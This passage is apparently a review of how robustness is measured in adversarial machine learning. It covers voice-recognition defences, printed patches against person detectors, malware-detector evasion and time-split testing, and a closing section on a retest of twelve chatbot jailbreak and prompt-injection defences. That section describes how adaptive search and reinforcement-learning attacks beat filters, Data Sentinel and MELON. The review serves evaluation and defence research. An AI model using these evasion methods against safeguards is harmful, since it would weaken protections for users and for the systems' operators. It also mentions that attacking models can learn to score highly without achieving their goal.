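The combined defence did better in both tests, but its lead shrank from about 32 points in the first to about 14 in the second. Had Chen and colleagues stopped after the first test, they would have reported a benefit more than twice as large. They deserve credit for attacking their own proposal harder than the alternatives. The tuned attack needed 27,500 runs of the model for each recording, compared with 100 against adversarial training alone. That is a real obstacle for someone sending requests to a bank's server, but a much smaller one for an attacker with a copy of the model.

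Adding a transformation to adversarial training did not always help. Adversarial training combined with smoothing or a lower sampling rate was less robust to PGD than adversarial training alone. Testing each component separately can therefore give the wrong idea of how they work together.

Image researchers had the same difficulty with diffusion purification, in which a generative model adds random noise to an image and then cleans it up before the classifier sees it. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had used faulty gradients and too few random draws. After they corrected both, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the system took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Xiao and colleagues independently confirmed the result. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws as a standard. In the voice experiments, 50 draws were enough for added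 noise, but accuracy with random grouping kept falling until about 275, so a fixed minimum can be too low. It is safer to keep adding draws until accuracy stops falling.

With a random defence, the attacker's chance of success also depends on how many tries they get. If an altered recording fools the system one time in five, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but ten attempts succeed at least once about 89% of the time. A system that locks the account after three failures is much safer than one that allows unlimited attempts, even if both use the same model.

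The random transformations withstood Chen and colleagues' three black-box attacks, the kind outsiders would usually have to use because they rarely have a company's model. But the randomness had made the attacks' estimates unreliable, much as rounding makes gradients unreliable. Chen and colleagues name an image attack that has beaten randomised defences, but leave adapting it to voices for later work. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue more generally that black-box tests overstate robustness unless the attack can adjust to the system's responses. In their image experiments, attacks that did this with reinforcement learning got past Blacklight, a leading defence that watches for suspiciously similar queries.

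### Sound played through the air

Chen and colleagues fed their recordings to the system as files rather than playing them through a loudspeaker, because travelling through air distorts an attack and they wanted to test against the strongest attacker. That caution is reasonable when judging a single defence, but it may mislead someone choosing between defences for a voice assistant. A comparison based only on files would leave out liveness detection, which distinguishes a human vocal tract from a loudspeaker and so cannot help when the attacker submits a file. Yet it may be among the most useful defences when the attacker has to play a sound in a room.

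The setting differed from consumer products in other ways too. Chen and colleagues tested open-source models rather than commercial services. The models had to identify which of several known people was speaking, whereas a phone that unlocks for its owner must recognise one person and reject strangers. The researchers expect similar results for that task but did not test it. In a preliminary experiment, their transformations also helped against synthetic speech, which was harder to stop than added noise.

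Attacks on real devices do not have to resemble added noise. A perturbation budget keeps a change small so that nobody notices it, but an ultrasonic command, like those in the 2025 smartphone experiments, can be strong and still go unnoticed. Readers cannot tell which voice defence is better by comparing the 98% blocking rate from those experiments with the 60.62% for random grouping, because the two figures concern different attackers, tasks and ways into the device.

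## Cameras and printed patches: choosing a metric that tracks protection

The perturbation budgets in the last section assume an attacker who can alter every pixel of a file. A person in front of a camera cannot do that, but can carry or wear an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern computed to cause detection errors. The patch can be as garish as the attacker likes because the limit applies to the area it covers, not how much each pixel changes.

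### Hiding a person, or inventing one

An object detector draws boxes on an image and gives each one a label and a confidence score. A home security camera might use one to send an alert when there is a person in the garden. In a hiding attack, a printed patch lowers the confidence score of the box around the person wearing it until the system discards the box. In an appearing attack, the patch makes the detector draw a box around something that isn't there.

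To make a hiding patch, the attacker pastes a trial version onto people in many photographs, varying its angle, size and brightness. The attacker then uses the gradient to adjust the patch so that it lowers the detector's confidence across all the photographs, and prints the result. The same print can work in scenes the attacker never photographed.

Most patch defences process the image before it reaches the detector. They locate the suspicious region, then cover it with a flat colour or repaint it. A defence can therefore fail by missing the patch, or by covering so much that the detector can no longer find the person.

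### Average precision at 0.5 overlap

Researchers first need a rule for when a box is right. They use intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Suppose a person's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size but 10 pixels too far right shares 3,000 pixels with the true box, and together they cover 5,000. The overlap is therefore 0.6, and the predicted box counts as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. If it is 20 pixels too far right, the overlap is 0.33 and it counts as wrong.

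To calculate average precision (AP), the tester sorts all the boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each correct box, the tester records the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. AP is the average of those values over all the people in the test, with zero for anyone the detector never found. For example, suppose a test contains three people and the detector draws three boxes: one around a person at 0.9 confidence, one around a coat stand at 0.8 and one around a second person at 0.7. AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 56%. If a patch hides the second person, AP falls to 33%.

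AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a patch halved all three scores, AP would still be 56%, but a camera that ignores boxes below 0.5 would report nobody. Attack success rate, calculated at the product's own threshold, would reveal that failure.

### One test for eleven defences

Until recently, published scores for patch defences were not comparable. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that earlier papers had used different attacks, settings and rules for placing the patch, so a defence might score higher only because it faced a weaker patch. Some papers reported only how accurately a defence found patches. Existing collections of patched images were also small, with 1,011 images in one and 9,266 in another.

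Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using only the task of detecting people. They made 94 types of patch and placed each in 1,000 photographs, which gave 94,000 images. They measured AP for people, attack success rate, processing time, and the overlap between the region a defence masked and the true patch.

The coverage is less even than it appears from those totals. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, 88 of the 94 patches come from eight of the attacks, and five of those eight are variants of two methods. The benchmark covers both attack goals, but its test of appearing attacks used a single patch, built against one detector.

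The table shows how the nine defences without a mathematical guarantee performed against hiding attacks. "Lowest" is a defence's worst AP across all combinations of detector and attack.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP, with patches | Lowest AP, with patches | Mean AP, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74% | – | 92.70% |
| NutNet | Regions that a network trained on clean images cannot reproduce | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
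| PAD | Regions that do not fit their surroundings | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a trained patch detector | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra label in a detector | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% |
| SAC | Patches, using a trained outlining network | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |
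| Jedi | Dense, unpredictable detail | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the detector | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% |
| DIFFender | Patches, using an image generator that also repaints them | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% |

The top three defences are within 0.6 points of each other on mean AP, but their worst results are up to 15 points apart. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a live camera. NutNet has the best worst-case result but loses 3.3 points on ordinary photographs, while NAPGuard loses almost nothing. A household camera may go years without a patch in view, so its maker could reasonably prefer NAPGuard.

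In the appearing test, a high AP means the attack worked, because the "person" is only a patch. NutNet and PAD cut AP to zero on all six detectors tested. Adyolo raised it on five of the six, which the researchers attribute to the patch detector's tendency to label the patch as a person.

The other two defences are certified, and their proofs cover only limited numbers and sizes of patches, so Zheng and colleagues tested them separately. With one patch per person, ObjectSeeker, the better of the two, kept 69.16% AP on the YOLOv3 detector, compared with 87.42% for NutNet. But that test measured performance against a single attack, not how many people the proof protects, and that proven protection is the reason to use a certified defence.

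### Finding the patch and saving the person

NAPGuard's masks matched the patches far better than any other defence's, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate with only average masks. Under AdvPatch, a standard hiding attack, NAPGuard's masks overlapped the patches by 65% and NutNet's by 21%, but AP for people was almost the same, at 74.4% and 72.3%. Under another attack, which uses a repeating texture, NAPGuard's masks were again more accurate, but NutNet had the higher AP, at 80.2% compared with 68.2%.

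An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Ten photographs each show one person behind a shop counter. The visible part of each person is 50 pixels wide and 60 high, or 3,000 pixels, and a patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers 1,600 of them. The first defence blacks out the whole visible person. Its mask contains the entire patch, and the overlap is 1,600/3,000, or 0.53, so all ten count as correct patch detections at the 0.5 threshold. AP for people is zero, because no one is left visible. The second defence covers only the middle 20 by 20 pixels of each patch. Its overlap is 0.25, so none of its masks count as correct patch detections. But if that is enough to disrupt the pattern, the detector finds all ten people.

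Real defences make milder versions of the first mistake. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD found and removed them but often mistook people for patches. They also found that defences located large patches more easily than small ones but protected people less well against the large ones, perhaps because masking a large patch hides more of the person.

Mask accuracy is still somewhat informative. Against the three strongest attacks for which Zheng and colleagues report both mask overlap and AP, DIFFender had the lowest overlap of six defences and came last or second to last on AP. They also conclude that AP on the attacked person agrees well with protection. This is nearly true by definition, because they judge protection by attack success rate, which, like AP, depends on whether the detector finds the person.

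Even AP can mislead if a researcher reports only the improvement. Most defences added little AP against patches designed to look natural, such as a picture of a dog. Zheng and colleagues count these results as defence failures and attribute them to natural patches differing from those the defences had learnt to recognise. But natural patches are also weaker attacks. An undefended detector still had 73.5% AP against one of them, and NAPGuard raised that by 7.8 points to 81.3%. Against T-SEA, a stronger and less natural patch, NAPGuard added 42.6 points but reached only 79.2%.

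### Adaptive attacks on patch defences

All the patches in the main table targeted the detectors, not the defences. When Zheng and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, many of the defences lost much of their effect, SAC most clearly. PAD was barely affected, and DIFFender did better than NutNet. Zmask and Jedi also remained fairly effective, apparently because patches that avoid the features they detect are weaker.

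This ranking may be unreliable. The researchers could not trace gradients through the large image model that PAD relies on, so they attacked PAD indirectly, by making the patch resemble its surroundings. DIFFender behaves randomly, which makes an attack harder to train. Earlier image defences looked strong under the same conditions until someone found a better attack. For five defences, including DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi, the adaptive attack came from the defence's own paper, so the developers had in effect designed the test of their own defence.

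The defences ranked differently in a later retest. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, added each defence to the same adversarially trained detector and attacked each combination adaptively. Two of the attacks used patches and two used patterns that cover a person's clothes. Their own defence, ASD, blurs regions with unusually strong detail at any of several scales.

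| Added defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt (larger patch) | AdvTexture (clothes) | AdvCaT (camouflage clothes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.46% | 9.59% | 29.08% | 39.59% |
| SAC | 55.46% | 9.01% | 26.05% | 40.98% |
| Jedi | 72.04% | 30.17% | 28.59% | 40.65% |
| LGS | 63.27% | 35.41% | 44.63% | 44.10% |
| NAPGuard | 82.13% | 36.84% | 27.57% | 41.31% |
| ASD | 88.00% | 62.04% | 70.08% | 54.64% |

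LGS beats Jedi on three of the four attacks here, though Zheng and colleagues had found LGS easier to bypass. They trained their patches to be smooth, which LGS does not detect, while the later team used the ordinary gradient of the defended system. The ranking of the two defences may therefore depend mostly on how each team designed its attacks.

ASD's lead is large, but its developers designed the attacks on it. They did try three kinds and report the most damaging. On a detector without adversarial training, ASD kept 71.68% AP under the plain gradient attack but only 58.78% when the patch used a narrow range of brightness. With adversarial training, the narrow-brightness attack was the least effective of the three. A tester who chose one adaptive attack in advance could easily have missed the most damaging one. Each rival defence faced only one adaptive attack.

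Patch size plays the same role here as the perturbation budget in the image tests. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence called FNC, which caps the strength of signals inside the detector. At the usual patch size, FNC kept AP above 53%, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. When they made the patch's sides 1.5 times as long, an adaptive patch removed the benefit, while AP under a static patch stayed above 60%.

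### What the 15.09% improvement measures

Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the defences on their new images and report an average improvement of 15.09%. This figure is in percentage points of AP, averaged over 21 combinations of defence and attack. AP for one combination, SAC against the AdvCloak patch, rose from 4.17% to 71.29%, which accounts for more than 3 of the 15 points. The median gain is about 8 points.

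AdvCloak was not in the training data, so what SAC learnt carried over to a new patch. But much of that gain was possible without the new dataset, because training SAC on the older collection of 9,266 images had already raised its AP against AdvCloak to 63.19%.

These patches were also static, since nobody had optimised them against the retrained defences. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds in which researchers retrained the detector YOLOv10 on patches, then made new patches against the retrained version. Later versions of the detector did better than earlier ones, but retraining only partly restored their performance against still newer patches. The gain from retraining is therefore likely to shrink once attackers respond to it.

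### From image files to printed patterns

Printing changes a patch's colours, and a patch on cloth can fold, so a printed attack is usually weaker than the digital original. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with an iPhone 16 Pro from up to nine metres away and under five levels of light. The patches lost strength with distance and worked best when they were within about 30 degrees of facing the camera. Defences that did well against digital patches generally did well against printed ones too, except PAD.

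Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a shirt and trousers made from a printed pattern, which they had optimised against three versions of one detector: undefended, adversarially trained, and protected by FNC. Two people wore the clothes while turning in front of a camera. The clothes hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96.09% of frames, and from each of nine defended versions in at least 64.84%. The attack was not adaptive for seven of those nine defences, because the pattern had not been optimised against them.

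Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested four sets of clothes, and for each one the attack success rate was the same with SAC or NAPGuard as with no defence. The two defences probably removed nothing. NAPGuard, the benchmark's most accurate patch finder, was trained on separate patches, not whole outfits.

Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences, 17.24%, when the clothes were rendered by computer. It came fifth when the clothes were real, and they hid the wearer in 87.50% of frames despite the defence. The researchers attribute Jedi's digital lead to unrealistic rendering. They also switched from AP to attack success rate, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, for the real clothes, and this change could account for some of the drop in rank.

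### Road tests on commercial cars

Many cars on sale read traffic signs with a camera, so attacks on sign recognition can be tested on finished products. The first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on these systems found that some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. However, most attacks did not work on other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than the original papers suggested.

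One likely reason is that researchers develop an attack using a model they have access to, and a car's model is secret. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares several attacks that create false STOP signs, in 1,000 simulated scenes. An older attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against the detector used to develop it, but no more than 20.4% of the time against any of seven others. The paper's new attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector mistakes for a sign even though they lack features people rely on, such as the word "STOP". Its average success rate across the eight detectors was 82.7%.

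DiffSign also worked outdoors. It succeeded in 83.3% of video frames overall when printed on posters 60 centimetres square and filmed from up to 30 metres away, but its STOP signs succeeded in only 47.8% of frames at night. The researchers argue that even the night-time signs could succeed every time against a complete commercial system.

An attack's success rate against a complete system can be higher or lower than its rate per frame, because commercial systems commonly remember where they have seen a sign and a detection can outlast the frame that produced it. Suppose a sign is in view for 30 frames, one detection is enough for the car to remember it, and an attack succeeds in 90% of frames, independently each time. An attacker showing a false sign needs to succeed in only one frame, which is practically certain. An attacker hiding a real sign has to succeed in all 30, and the chance of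 that is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%.

Real frames are not independent, and a car may require several detections before it reacts, so the true gap is probably smaller. But the memory still protects drivers against hidden signs and makes false ones more dangerous, and a benchmark that scores each image separately cannot measure either effect. The same would apply to a security camera that sends an alert after a single detection. A patch would have to hide an intruder in every frame to prevent an alert, but it would only have to make the camera detect a false person in one frame to cause one.

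## Malware detectors for home devices: simulating threats that are new and still work

Unlike a picture with a few altered pixels, a program with one wrong change may no longer work. A simulated attack on a malware detector therefore has to produce malware that evades the detector and still does its job. If the tester checks only for evasion, the attack success rate may include files that could not harm anyone.

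Many detectors are static, meaning they inspect a file without running it. They extract features, such as the permissions an app requests or the functions it imports, and a model classifies the resulting list of numbers, called a feature vector. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro test such detectors on Android apps in *More Is Never Less* (2026), partly because Android has large collections of apps with known dates and many detectors that use the same features. For the same reasons, the evidence on this question is much better for phones than for routers or home cameras.

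### A feature vector without a program

In this invented example, a detector for home computers records which of three things a program imports: a networking library, that library's "connect" function, and an image library. The malware uses "connect" to reach its operator.

| Version | Networking library | "Connect" function | Image library | Could a program produce this? | Would the malware still work? |
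|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Change A | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | – |
| Change B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Probably not |
| Change C | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Probably |

Change A may fool the detector, but no program can import a function from a library without importing the library. Change B describes a possible program, but one that can no longer contact its operator. Change C only adds something harmless.

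A feature-space attack edits the numbers directly, and a problem-space attack edits the program. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses only feature-space attacks, partly because they are easier to control. Herzog and colleagues regard such attacks as only a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker could do. A detector that withstands a thorough feature-space attack should also withstand real programs with the same changes. But a detector that fails may have failed only on vectors like Change A, and a comparison could then rank it below a rival that is easier to evade with working malware. Similarly, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) find that research on intrusion detection for connected devices has often overlooked the practical constraints on attackers.

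### Keeping the malware working

The usual way to alter Android malware is to copy self-contained pieces of code into it from harmless apps. Because the attacker only adds code, the original functions should still work. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) follows four established rules for such changes. An attacker must be able to make them in practice, and they must preserve the malicious behaviour, look plausible to someone inspecting the result, and survive any processing before the file reaches the detector.

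McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each piece of code changes the features, so they could calculate the effect of an addition without building a new app each time. This made 379,680 attack evaluations feasible, but they infer that the altered malware still works rather than running it to check. Herzog and colleagues use the same shortcut and allow up to 100 additions to one app, which they call a high-dose stress test. The inference is probably least reliable for apps with that many additions.

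Running altered malware samples is slower but shows whether they still work. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports testing 30 altered ransomware samples on a computer with an antivirus product that also monitors how programs behave. All 30 evaded it, encrypted files and displayed their ransom messages.

*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition with separate tracks for two kinds of attack. One track scores detectors against altered feature vectors and the other against altered apps, with at most 100 changed features in each. Entrants must first keep their false alarm rate at or below 1%, so nobody can win by blocking nearly everything.

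A December 2024 study examined malware detection in the consumer internet of things, meaning household devices with a network connection. Its hybrid detector, which combined methods, had a detection rate of up to 99.11%. Its attack evaded detectors in up to 100% of cases, and the altered samples evaded another detector 95.15% of the time. The "up to" figures are best results, so they are a poor guide to typical performance. The 95.15% figure is more informative because it shows that the evasion worked on more than one detector. But all the evasion figures measure danger to a household only to the extent that the altered files still ran and did harm.

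### Giving unrealistic samples less weight

*Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025) proposes correcting the attack success rate when an attack produces unrealistic samples. Silva's tool, AURORA, tests models that classify tabular data. It measures how far each numerical value has moved and how many category columns have changed. It adds a penalty if the categories make no sense, for example if a record belongs to two categories at once or has a value of 2 where only 0 and 1 are possible. The further the total distance exceeds a threshold derived from the dataset, the less the sample counts towards the attack success rate.

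Silva's case study used records of network traffic. Most of the attacks came from image research and did not produce valid or realistic samples. Making the samples valid lowered the attack success rate. AURORA then reports one robustness score averaged over all the attacks and another based on the most damaging attack for each metric.

Giving impossible samples less weight is still a compromise. Suppose 60 of 100 altered samples evade a detector, but 40 of those 60 could not exist. The plain success rate is 60%. If impossible samples count half, the rate falls to 40%, although only 20 samples could reach a user. But 20% may be too low, because an attacker who searched only among possible changes might have found more that worked.

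An altered program's distance from the original is also a poor guide to whether the malware still works. An app with a hundred harmless additions is far from the original but may run perfectly, while a single changed instruction can stop a program from starting. AURORA's adjustment helps spot attacks that were unsuited to the data, but it cannot replace testing the altered program.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

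Even a test on working malware may reveal little about how a detector handles new threats if the detector was trained on closely related samples. Malware comes in families of related programs. If a researcher splits several years of apps at random, most families end up in both the training and the test set, and the detector trains on some apps that are newer than some of those in the test set.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. They set three conditions for a realistic test:

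- Every training app is older than every test app.
- The malware and the harmless apps come from the same period, since otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test matches the share in the real world, which they put at about 10%.

They scored detectors by *F*<sub>1</sub>, which combines precision with recall, the share of malware caught:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

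| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Same dates, but 90% malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that correct dates are not enough. MaMaDroid scores 0.32 on the future period with a realistic share of malware, but appears almost perfect on the same period when the share is unrealistic.

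To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues average the score across *N* monthly tests, a measure they call area under time (AUT):

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_1(k)+F_1(k+1)}{2}$$

MaMaDroid would have ranked first on published scores, but over the two years a neural network scored 0.64, ahead of DREBIN's 0.58. DREBIN did better than the neural network in the first few months, but AUT doesn't show this because it averages scores over time. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in successive months has an AUT of 0.6, and so does one that scores 0.6 every month. The first may be better for a product that receives monthly updates, and the second for a device that nobody updates.

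In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the work, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) enlarged the collection to 259,230 apps over five years and added case studies of Windows and PDF malware, where the decline was less pronounced. A Windows test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) illustrates such a milder decline. A detector trained on three months of files continued to rank malware above harmless files almost perfectly in later months, so an overall ranking score would have hidden two problems. An alarm threshold meant to give 0.1% false alarms gave 0.62% in one month. Families absent from training also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught 70–96% of them, compared with 97–99% of known families.

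Android malware detectors still become much less effective over time. McFadden and colleagues applied the *TESSERACT* rules to seven of them, using 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. The average *F*<sub>1</sub> was 0.80 in the first month after training and 0.27 over three years. Having experts label 400 new apps a month for retraining raised the three-year figure to 0.50.

Those results are not directly comparable with the 2018 ones because the studies define malware differently. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, and left out apps flagged by one to three. McFadden and colleagues required only two, which brings in more doubtful cases. When they raised the requirement to four, the detectors' error rate on 2022 malware fell from 63.8% to 46.9%.

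The test dates can also favour one detector by chance. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) recommends repeating the test over several rolling periods. It also warns that the 10% malware share may be out of date. *TIF* (2025) adds that malware families arrive unevenly, so a year-by-year comparison may partly reflect which families happened to appear in each year.

A time-ordered test shows how a detector would have coped with real changes that its developers had not seen. However, it counts as threats only the malware that antivirus companies eventually recognised, because malware that no engine flags is labelled harmless in the data. The criminals behind these threats may not have tried to evade the detector being tested, so a good score over time is weak evidence that it would withstand a direct attack.

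### Withholding part of the attack

A researcher can also make some attacks new to the detector by keeping them out of training. McFadden and colleagues did this with adversarial training, which needs altered malware, and compared two attacks for producing it. At each step, APG adds the piece of code that lowers the detector's score most, while REPLICANT learns a strategy through reinforcement learning.

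After training against the APG attack, a random forest (a detector built from many decision trees) looked strong when tested against APG, which succeeded 7.8% of the time. But REPLICANT, an attack left out of the training, succeeded 77.4% of the time. Across all seven detectors, training against APG gave average success rates of 35.6% for APG and 62.4% for REPLICANT. Training against REPLICANT generalised better, with average success rates of 9.9% for REPLICANT and 16.3% for APG.

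The researchers then withheld modifications instead of a strategy. They trained the detectors on half of the available pieces of code and gave the attacker only that half. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. When they returned the other half to the attacker in steps, without retraining the detectors, its success rate rose to 91.3%. A developer who published only the 8.7% figure would be reporting how well the defence works against an attacker limited to the code used in training.

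Withholding an attack from training tests whether a defence generalises beyond the examples it saw, but the result depends on how different the withheld attack is. Here, both the training half and the withheld half consisted of code from harmless apps, and the detectors still failed. A wholly different technique, such as encrypting the malicious code, might have evaded them more or less often, and splitting known modifications cannot show which.

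### Letting the attacker respond

An adaptive attacker creates new threats by responding to the defence. REPLICANT can run as a black-box attack that receives only the detector's verdict on whether a file is malicious, with at most 20 queries per file. It is first run against a substitute detector. McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of using the results of that first stage, over 1,764 combinations of substitute and target. When the attacker sent the target finished samples that had evaded the substitute, 43.3% also evaded the target, compared with 78.8% when the attacker could keep changing each sample after a rejection. Both methods used the same materials, so a static test, which uses only the finished samples, would have missed nearly half of the successful evasions.

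As the detectors aged, they became easier to evade as well as less accurate. The adaptive attack succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the training year, 78.7% from the following year and 95.4% from three years later. These rates cover only malware that all the detectors caught before the attack, so they exclude malware that the ageing detectors already missed.

McFadden and colleagues' best defence combines monthly retraining with fresh adversarial examples. It kept *F*<sub>1</sub> at 0.49 over three years and held the success rate of black-box attacks to 0.8%. But the attacker's strategy stayed fixed in this test while the defence changed every month, so an attacker who also retrained would probably do better. McFadden and colleagues also note that the attack success rates depend on the modifications they gave the attacker and are not an upper limit.

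### Zero evasion and missed malware

Herzog and colleagues took a different approach and built a detector, MalSets, that added code cannot fool. Many detectors in effect add up the evidence. If malware has 5 points of suspicious evidence and each harmless addition subtracts 1, six additions make it look harmless. MalSets instead keeps the strongest value that any single feature gives to each of its internal signals, and no signal can count in an app's favour. For an app with features *S* and any additions *o*, the malware score *f* therefore satisfies

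$$f(S\cup o)\ge f(S)$$

They compared their detectors with twelve existing ones, training on data from 2021 and testing on data from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly retraining. The table gives some of the results. The last column shows results for when the attacker alters all the malware and the altered apps are also used in retraining.

| Detector | *F*<sub>1</sub>, no attack | Evasion by white-box attack | *F*<sub>1</sub>, all malware altered |
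|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the restriction on signals | 0.481 | 96.5% | 0.367 |
| DRMD | 0.436 | 100% | 0.323 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% | 0.384 |
| Random forest | 0.383 | 100% | 0.075 |
| DREBIN | 0.305 | 100% | 0.000 |
| MonoGBT | 0.239 | 0% | 0.239 |
| DeepDrebin+ | 0.131 | 0% | 0.131 |

MalSets and DeepDrebin+ tie on evasion rate, although DeepDrebin+ has by far the lowest *F*<sub>1</sub> without an attack. The evasion rate counts only malware that the detector caught before the attacker changed it, so a detector that catches very little can still score 0%. *F*<sub>1</sub> under attack also counts the malware that the detector missed from the start.

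MalSets's guarantee lowers its *F*<sub>1</sub> by almost 0.10 when nobody attacks, because harmless features can no longer clear an innocent app. Under attack, its lead over the unrestricted version is only 0.017, but this grows to 0.081 when the attacker keeps altering each app until it is also unlikely to be chosen for expert labelling. The guarantee covers only additions to an app. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can also remove or disguise code, but they did not test those attacks.

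## Twelve chatbot defences retested by stronger attackers

Developers of chatbot defences rely mostly on tests, because nobody can list every way to word a request to a chatbot. By 2025 those tests typically used a fixed set of prompts that had worked on earlier models, or a general-purpose attack that took no account of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, published the study at USENIX Security in 2026.

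### The twelve defences

Three of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, so that the model is more likely to keep following it. RPO (robust prompt optimisation) searches automatically for extra wording that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector are separate filters that try to recognise and block attacks.

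Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it is probably following instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarise. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the outside material and not from the user.

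Nasr and colleagues tested RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The other ten defences are meant to stop prompt injections. The researchers tested eight of these on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an assistant reads messages, files and calendar entries, some of them written by an attacker.

### Propose, score, select, update

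Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the model's probabilities for possible words, and black-box with only the finished answer.

At any of these levels, an attack can follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more attacks.
2. Score each by how close it came to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of proposing attacks, and start again.

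Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. One used gradients, which work less well on text than on images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, while a word can only be replaced with another word. This problem is separate from gradient masking. The researchers consider gradient attacks unreliable and used them only against RPO.

In the reinforcement learning version, an attacking model had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each test case. Training then made the model more likely to use the kinds of wording that had worked better. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the best earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no score would not have guided the search before its first success. In the fourth version, people wrote the attacks.

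The attackers also had information that an outsider might not. The reinforcement learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, and the search attacker received each filter's verdict and confidence score. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, since an attacking model can learn to get high scores without achieving its goal.

### Results for the twelve

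The table compares each defence's result in a weaker test with its result in the retest. The four filter rows show results for an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON row shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's text gives no separate earlier figure for RPO, Circuit Breakers or StruQ.

| Defence | Approach | Success rate in weaker test | Success rate in retest | Retest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
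| Spotlighting | Prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Search |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98%; 96% | Reinforcement learning; gradient |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | Search |
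| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Near 0% | Bypassed in every case | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | Secret | 23% | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the defence | Search |

The attacker had to get past Data Sentinel's check and make the model do a different task, such as sorting spam instead of judging the mood of a text. The result reported is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, not an ordinary success rate. It was more than 80%, about the same as for a model with no defence.

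Attackers did better against MELON when they knew how it worked. MELON relies on a second run that uses a harmless instruction. The search attacker reached a 76% success rate without knowing that MELON existed, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design could aim for that deliberately, and reached 95%.

### How much of the protection came from the model

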